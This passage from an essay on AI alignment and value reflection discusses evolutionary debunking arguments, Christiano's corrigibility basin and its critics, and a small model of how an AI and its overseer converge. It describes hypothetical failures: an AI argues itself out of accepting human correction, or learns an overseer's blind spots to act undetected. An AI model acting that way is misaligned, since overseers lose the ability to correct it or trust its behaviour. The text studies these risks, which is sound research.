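One response is to tolerate vagueness. Some people are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins, and some things may definitely matter to you even if other questions about your values have no answer. Carlsmith accepts a version of this. None of your plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for you, even if those selves disagree about everything else.

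Counting only what all the endpoints share works less well the more the endpoints differ. In Freivogel's simulations, for example, no sentence was accepted at every endpoint. Designers of a value learner could still try this by running the loop from many sets of seed labels and acting only on the verdicts that every run shares. But if all the runs used the same base model, their agreement might reflect only that model's inductive bias.

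The philosopher Alex Horne considers a democratic solution and one modeled on trusteeship, and concludes that we are completely free to decide which ideal self has authority over us. This gives a determinate answer once someone has chosen, but the answer depends on the person as they are now. A cautious person could change in small steps, with each version of themselves approving the next. Small steps make each change easier to assess, but they don't limit the total change. A KL penalty has the same limitation when its reference model is updated every round.

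Moral realists, who think that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, can treat different endpoints as evidence of error. For them, the best procedure is the one most likely to find those facts. They then need a reason to think that human reflection tracks the facts, and proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments dispute that it does.

### How far a debunking argument could move values

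Suppose you discover that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example to introduce arguments that treat evolution like the pill. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our values by favoring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true.

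Some of these arguments apply to all moral beliefs, while others apply to only a few. One is that evolution undermines our confidence in self-interest but not in impartial benevolence. Another is that our preference for our own species comes from tribalism and is therefore unjustified. Someone who accepted both could follow reasoning that looks careful at every step and end up with values very far from those of most people.

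The arguments can matter even if moral facts depend on our attitudes. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people would settle on after a certain kind of fully informed reflection, and that people reflecting in this way would drop the belief that wasting food is always wrong once they learned how it evolved. Evidence about the belief's evolution would then be evidence against it.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the arguments are, and Dale and Saad show how a person's response depends on what they already believe. Suppose two people accept that evolution would undermine all moral beliefs if moral facts were independent of our attitudes. The one who thinks moral facts are independent may give up their moral beliefs, while the one who thinks moral facts depend on our attitudes can keep theirs. Learning the same fact can therefore make two people's moral beliefs differ more than before.

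If developers taught an AI system to discard values that come from tribalism, it might also stop valuing friends and family. It might respond acceptably to each debunking argument on its own but not to a long sequence of them. It could also apply such arguments to its own values, which come from training by people who often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. A disposition to accept human correction comes from the same training, so the arguments could undermine that too.

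Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err toward changing its values too little, because a wrong response to such an argument could make a safe system dangerous, whereas a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. The drawback of this caution is that it preserves more of the starting values, much as a higher weight on faithfulness does in formal models of reflection. They don't test the parliament, so it is unknown whether models built in similar ways would disagree often enough to block a shared mistake.

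### Christiano's basin around corrigibility

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that developers don't have to get an AI's values exactly right. An AI is corrigible, in his broad sense, if it helps people notice and fix its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI wants to do what its overseer currently prefers.
2. The overseer would prefer the AI's understanding of those preferences to improve, and even an AI with a rough understanding can tell this.
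3. The AI therefore helps the overseer correct it, and builds successors that do the same.
4. Each version is closer to what the overseer wants than the one before.

A whole neighborhood of starting points would then lead to acceptable outcomes. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, instead of along a balance beam.

In support of the second step, Christiano points out that some preferences are easy to predict. An AI needs little insight into people to know that they want it to switch off when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with an AI that pursues its own estimate of people's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to that end. If that estimate were slightly wrong, the AI and its overseer would become adversaries.

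Christiano calls the argument informal and simplified, and accepts that some small changes to an AI's design could push it out of the ravine. He also mostly sets aside whether the AI's predictions would stay accurate in situations unlike its training.

Much of the argument depends on the first step. An AI can know that its overseer wants to correct it and not care, so knowledge alone doesn't place it in the basin. Training has to make the AI care, and the AI has to keep caring as it learns more. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how it might stop. A capable agent has to reconsider plans that aren't working, and this habit could lead it to reconsider its highest goals as well. The researchers found that more capable OpenAI models had less stable preferences, but they tested preferences only in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are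 now several generations old.

### When the visible errors run out

The fourth step assumes that the overseer can find the remaining errors. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a reply to Christiano, disputes this with an analogy. A designer who can test a cargo ship only on a lake would soon fix every leak, but the ship still has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests can't show whether it will, so the designer needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

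The reply describes several flaws that might appear in an AI only after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. For example, an AI might seek the approval of an imagined overseer. As it becomes more capable, it might learn this overseer's blind spots so well that it can do things the overseer would reject on reflection but wouldn't notice. Developers could train against each bad behavior they saw, but this might hide the cause instead of removing it.

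The AI could help look for such flaws, and the reply accepts that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds somewhat. But the AI would also be guessing about how it will change. The reply concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, based on imagining possible flaws and judging how likely each one is. It acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the danger.

Experiments have done little to settle the dispute. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, also expects a basin of attraction around it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said there were essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the proposal.

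### Whether the overseer's values improve

Even if Christiano's argument succeeds, the AI ends up serving its overseer's preferences, which may themselves be mistaken. Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives several examples. An overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, prefer advisors who agree with them, or fail to recognize messages that an AI has optimized to persuade. Dai's argument runs as follows:

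1. A corrigible AI moves toward its overseer's actual preferences.
2. Those preferences may be a distorted version of the overseer's true values.
3. The outcome is therefore good only if the overseer and the AI together move from the distorted values to the true ones, which requires a second basin, around human values.
4. If that basin is broad, an AI that learns human values directly could also start with errors and still end up in the right place.

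On this argument, corrigibility loses much of its claimed advantage over direct value learning.

A small model shows why the second basin matters. Let a be the weight, from 0 to 100, that the AI gives to animal suffering, and let h be the weight its overseer gives. In each round, the AI moves halfway toward the overseer. The overseer may move a tenth of the way toward the AI, and may also move 2% of the way toward the weight r that they would give after ideal reflection:

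new a = a + 0.5 · (h − a)

new h = h + 0.1 · (a − h) + 0.02 · (r − h)

Suppose the AI starts at 10, the overseer starts at 40, and r is 80. The table gives the AI's weight for three kinds of overseer.

| Overseer | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Moves only toward the AI | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Moves toward the AI and toward r | 41 | 71 | 80 |

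In all three cases, the AI and the overseer nearly agree within ten rounds. At that point, the first and third cases look almost the same, although one is at its endpoint and the other has barely begun to approach 80. In the second case, any weight on which both agree is a fixed point, and the AI's starting error has moved the overseer from 40 to 35, even though the AI accepted correction in every round.

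Only the pull toward r makes the endpoint independent of where the two begin. An overseer who avoids arguments against their own beliefs would reduce that pull, perhaps to zero. If ideal reflection has several possible endpoints, there may also be no single r.

Dai's fourth step needs a further assumption, because people might improve their values through argument and experience while an AI that had learned an early version of those values kept acting on that version. A reader replied to Dai that corrigibility at least aims to avoid making a wrong guess permanent. Dai answered that a corrigible AI could also make mistakes permanent if its overseer didn't want to hear criticism. With a value learner, developers might notice the problem by inspecting what it had learned about how people want to change their values.

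Another reader suggested that the basin may be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. It is probably harder to be wrong about general principles of good reasoning than about specific moral questions, so someone with sound principles might recover from many specific errors. A third reader worried that a series of changes could each seem reasonable at the time but lead to a society we would now reject, such as one whose members only stimulate their own pleasure centers. Dai leaves open whether a broad basin exists and how anyone could find out.

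### Can a value learner correct its own goals?

Some writers on alignment make a stronger claim, that a sufficiently capable AI whose values are nearly right will converge to full alignment:

1. People built the AI for a purpose, but they can make mistakes, so the goals they gave it may not match that purpose.
2. The AI understands this and cares more about the purpose than about its current goals.
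3. It therefore treats its goals as a hypothesis about what people would endorse if they were fully informed, and gathers evidence to improve it.
4. Its research removes errors faster than it adds them.

Proponents accept that the AI can't use its current goals to decide whether to replace them, because it would then choose to keep them. They also accept that an AI with no interest in what people want is outside the basin. The second step therefore requires the AI to be partly aligned already. An AI can understand that people made it for a purpose and still not care about that purpose, just as people can understand evolution without trying to have as many children as possible.

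The third step requires evidence that distinguishes true values from false ones. Suppose Dan says he wants to quit smoking but keeps smoking. Perhaps he values his health and has a weak will, or perhaps he values smoking and says otherwise to please his family. If both hypotheses predict everything Dan says and does equally well, Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities. The AI's prior then determines which hypothesis it favors, however long it watches Dan.

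The AI could ask Dan when he is calm and well informed. This helps only if the AI assumes that his calm answers reveal his values better than his habits do, and an AI that assumes this has already chosen an idealizing procedure. Proponents allow that reflection might not have a single limit, and suggest that the AI could then follow the direction of improvement until that direction became ambiguous.

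### What a closed loop lacks

A value learner that keeps observing people and a corrigible AI that keeps asking its overseer both resemble the mixed loop, because they receive new information from outside in every round. If a share s of each training set comes from outside and the model otherwise copies its own answers, its distance from the outside source is multiplied by 1 − s each round. The distance halves in about three rounds with 20% outside labels and in about 69 rounds with 1%.

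A self-labeling loop has no such pull if the model predicts what the overseer would say and then trains on its own predictions. Wherever a prediction is wrong, the new label repeats the error. Even if the model's goal really is to match the overseer's values, the loop gives it no information about where its predictions are wrong. Asking it to predict what the overseer would say after ideal reflection doesn't help either, because the prediction still comes from the same model.

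Adding a few real answers from the overseer may not be enough to correct the model if the loop also makes the model's most likely answers more likely. As in the majority loop with retained seed labels, a model that starts out favoring wrong answers strongly enough could continue to favor them, however often the overseer repeats the same answers.
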